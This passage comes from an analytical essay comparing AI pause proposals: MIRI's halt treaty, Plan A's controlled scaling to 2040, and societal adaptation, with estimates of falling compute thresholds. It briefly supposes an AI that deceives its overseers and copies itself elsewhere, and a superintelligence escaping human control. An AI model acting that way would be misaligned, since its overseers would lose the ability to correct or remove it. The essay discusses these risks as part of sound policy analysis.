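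The warning in this model begins when a leader trains a dangerous AI, but MIRI wants the halt to begin before anyone trains one. Under its plan, officials would therefore have to infer the danger from their tests of smaller, permitted models. Those tests could reveal steady progress in methods, but not a new approach that somebody had kept secret.

### Adapting to what will spread anyway

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) start from the problem of the falling limit. They call restrictions that reach individual citizens "both impractical and undesirable", but think rules based on relative performance may remain feasible for longer. For example, a rule that covered only the most advanced models of the day would never reach a home computer, but it would let older abilities spread.

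Society would then have to cope with those abilities. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI ability without changing who has it. They sort the possible measures by when they take effect:

- avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt
- defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed
- remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded

For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance might mean detecting intruders early and agreeing with other countries to prosecute them. Defenders could use AI to find and patch flaws in the grid's software. Remedies include backup power for hospitals and regular drills in restarting the grid. These measures work whether the attacker trained a model in a data centre or at home, so they don't require anyone to inspect home computers.

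Some biological defences don't rely on computers. Someone who has used a model to design a dangerous virus still has to make it. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker who already has the necessary knowledge.

Preparing defences takes time. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and checks whether it worked. They note that governments took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. At that speed, even nine years of warning would be too little, so much of the work would have to start before the dangerous ability exists. American research agencies have already funded work on protecting infrastructure in anticipation of AI that finds software flaws.

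Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well each would work. Their framework is a good way to look for defences, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much harm those defences would prevent.

If some defences proved effective, governments could relax the limit. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that regulators could raise or drop a threshold once adequate protection exists or models of that size have proved safe. A limit meant only to prevent cyberattacks, for instance, wouldn't have to keep falling after defenders had secured the systems at risk.

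The time could also be used to improve verification, for example by developing the tamper-resistant chip devices that Scher and colleagues hope for. They suggest funding trial inspections before any treaty exists. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the monitoring technology for Plan A's data centres would take one or two years to get ready. These measures would make it harder to hide a large project during a halt, but they would not solve the problem of home computers.

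### Attacks that are cheaper than their defences

Scher and colleagues call defensive technology a noble aim but think it is insufficient, because some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and infeasibly difficult to defend against. Pilz and colleagues similarly write that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

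Attackers can also have a temporary advantage where defence would eventually win. Scher and colleagues accept that it may be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but they expect a period when AI can attack those systems before they are fully secured. The diffusion model partly addresses this problem, because the leading developers could start looking for flaws before anyone else had an equally good AI model. But the owners of old equipment must also install the repairs, and some might take longer than this head start lasts.

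A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought of, such as advanced nanotechnology or new forms of psychological manipulation. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against, but they don't base this on an estimate of how many such technologies exist. Their claim is more persuasive for a superintelligence than for a model that only matches today's best.

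Adaptation therefore seems best suited to the misuse of abilities that people already understand. A bank can train its staff to recognise fraudulent emails and compensate customers if a few get through. MIRI mainly fears a superintelligence that escapes human control, in which case a single failure anywhere could be catastrophic.

Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control among their examples but concentrate on a gradual version, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Society could require human approval for the most important decisions, audit the AI's choices and remove a system that performed badly. These measures depend on people still being able to remove the system. They would probably do little against an AI that could deceive its overseers and copy itself elsewhere.

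Using a leader's better AI for defence has a similar weakness. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that if advanced models are hard to control, defenders may be unable to rely on them either. They conclude that governments may need ways to prevent some models from being built, including moratoria on specific areas of research, a position fairly close to MIRI's.

Scher and colleagues would treat the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every country, because a single one might be enough to endanger them all. As a last resort, their draft lets members sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy them with military strikes. These threats are credible against a data centre but nearly useless against a home computer that nobody has found, so the draft depends on either ending the halt before home training becomes dangerous or preventing it from ever becoming dangerous.

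### When each plan would end

MIRI's draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend). Experts would also have to agree that the methods work on a superintelligence. There would have to be strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

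In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a more controlled increase in AI ability. The United States and China raise a shared ceiling on ability during the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade, when AI is as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them for alignment research. Once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give the AIs final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected and other human leaders keep control of ordinary policy.

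| Term | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable AI allowed | Roughly what exists at the start | Equal to the best human experts |
| Direction of the ceiling on ability | Level | Up until the mid-2030s, then level |
| Intended end | No date | Handover around 2040 |
| If alignment is still unsolved | Halt continues | Pause continues |

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander gives several reasons to hurry. Treaties break down. The START agreements on nuclear arms lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might be able to build a decisive military AI in a little over a decade. And once people could train dangerous models on the sort of hardware a university owns, no one could be sure that others were keeping the agreement.

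MIRI's main objection to this schedule is that it relies on AIs to do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first human-level AIs could solve the problem quickly or that anyone could trust their answers. More capable AIs would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. Plan A's guarded data centres are designed to get useful work out of AIs that may not be trustworthy. If that fails, Plan A will have created the systems that MIRI's halt is meant to prevent.

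The limit would have to fall further in an open-ended halt. If research restrictions held progress to 1.2-fold a year, the threshold for MIRI's ban would fall from 10^24 to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in ten years, still 43 times what a fairly fast home computer can do in a year. After thirty years it would be almost down to that computer's yearly output. If progress were threefold a year, the threshold would fall to 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP in ten years, which the same computer could do in less than two days. MIRI doesn't want to monitor home computers, so at that rate the halt would stop working long before its exit conditions were likely to be met.

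Plan A never has to lower its legal ceiling, but the compute needed to match its best models outside the guarded data centres still falls. Suppose the last model before the pause takes 10^28 FLOP to train in 2035. If the requirement then fell threefold a year, matching that model in 2040 would take about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or a year's work for 11,000 of today's fast home computers. By about 2048, a single one could do it in a year. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, that would be possible in 2041. The faster rate is quite possible, because Plan A would require companies to publish their methods and would have a great many expert-level AIs available for research.

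A handover in 2040 would therefore come before home training became dangerous, though perhaps only just. Aligned AIs would presumably then help to police home training, since someone could still train an AI without using the solution to alignment. But Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, note that Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. A long extension would leave Plan A's governments with a choice that MIRI's draft is meant to avoid. They would have to monitor home computers or accept that somebody may use one to train an AI as capable as the best human experts.
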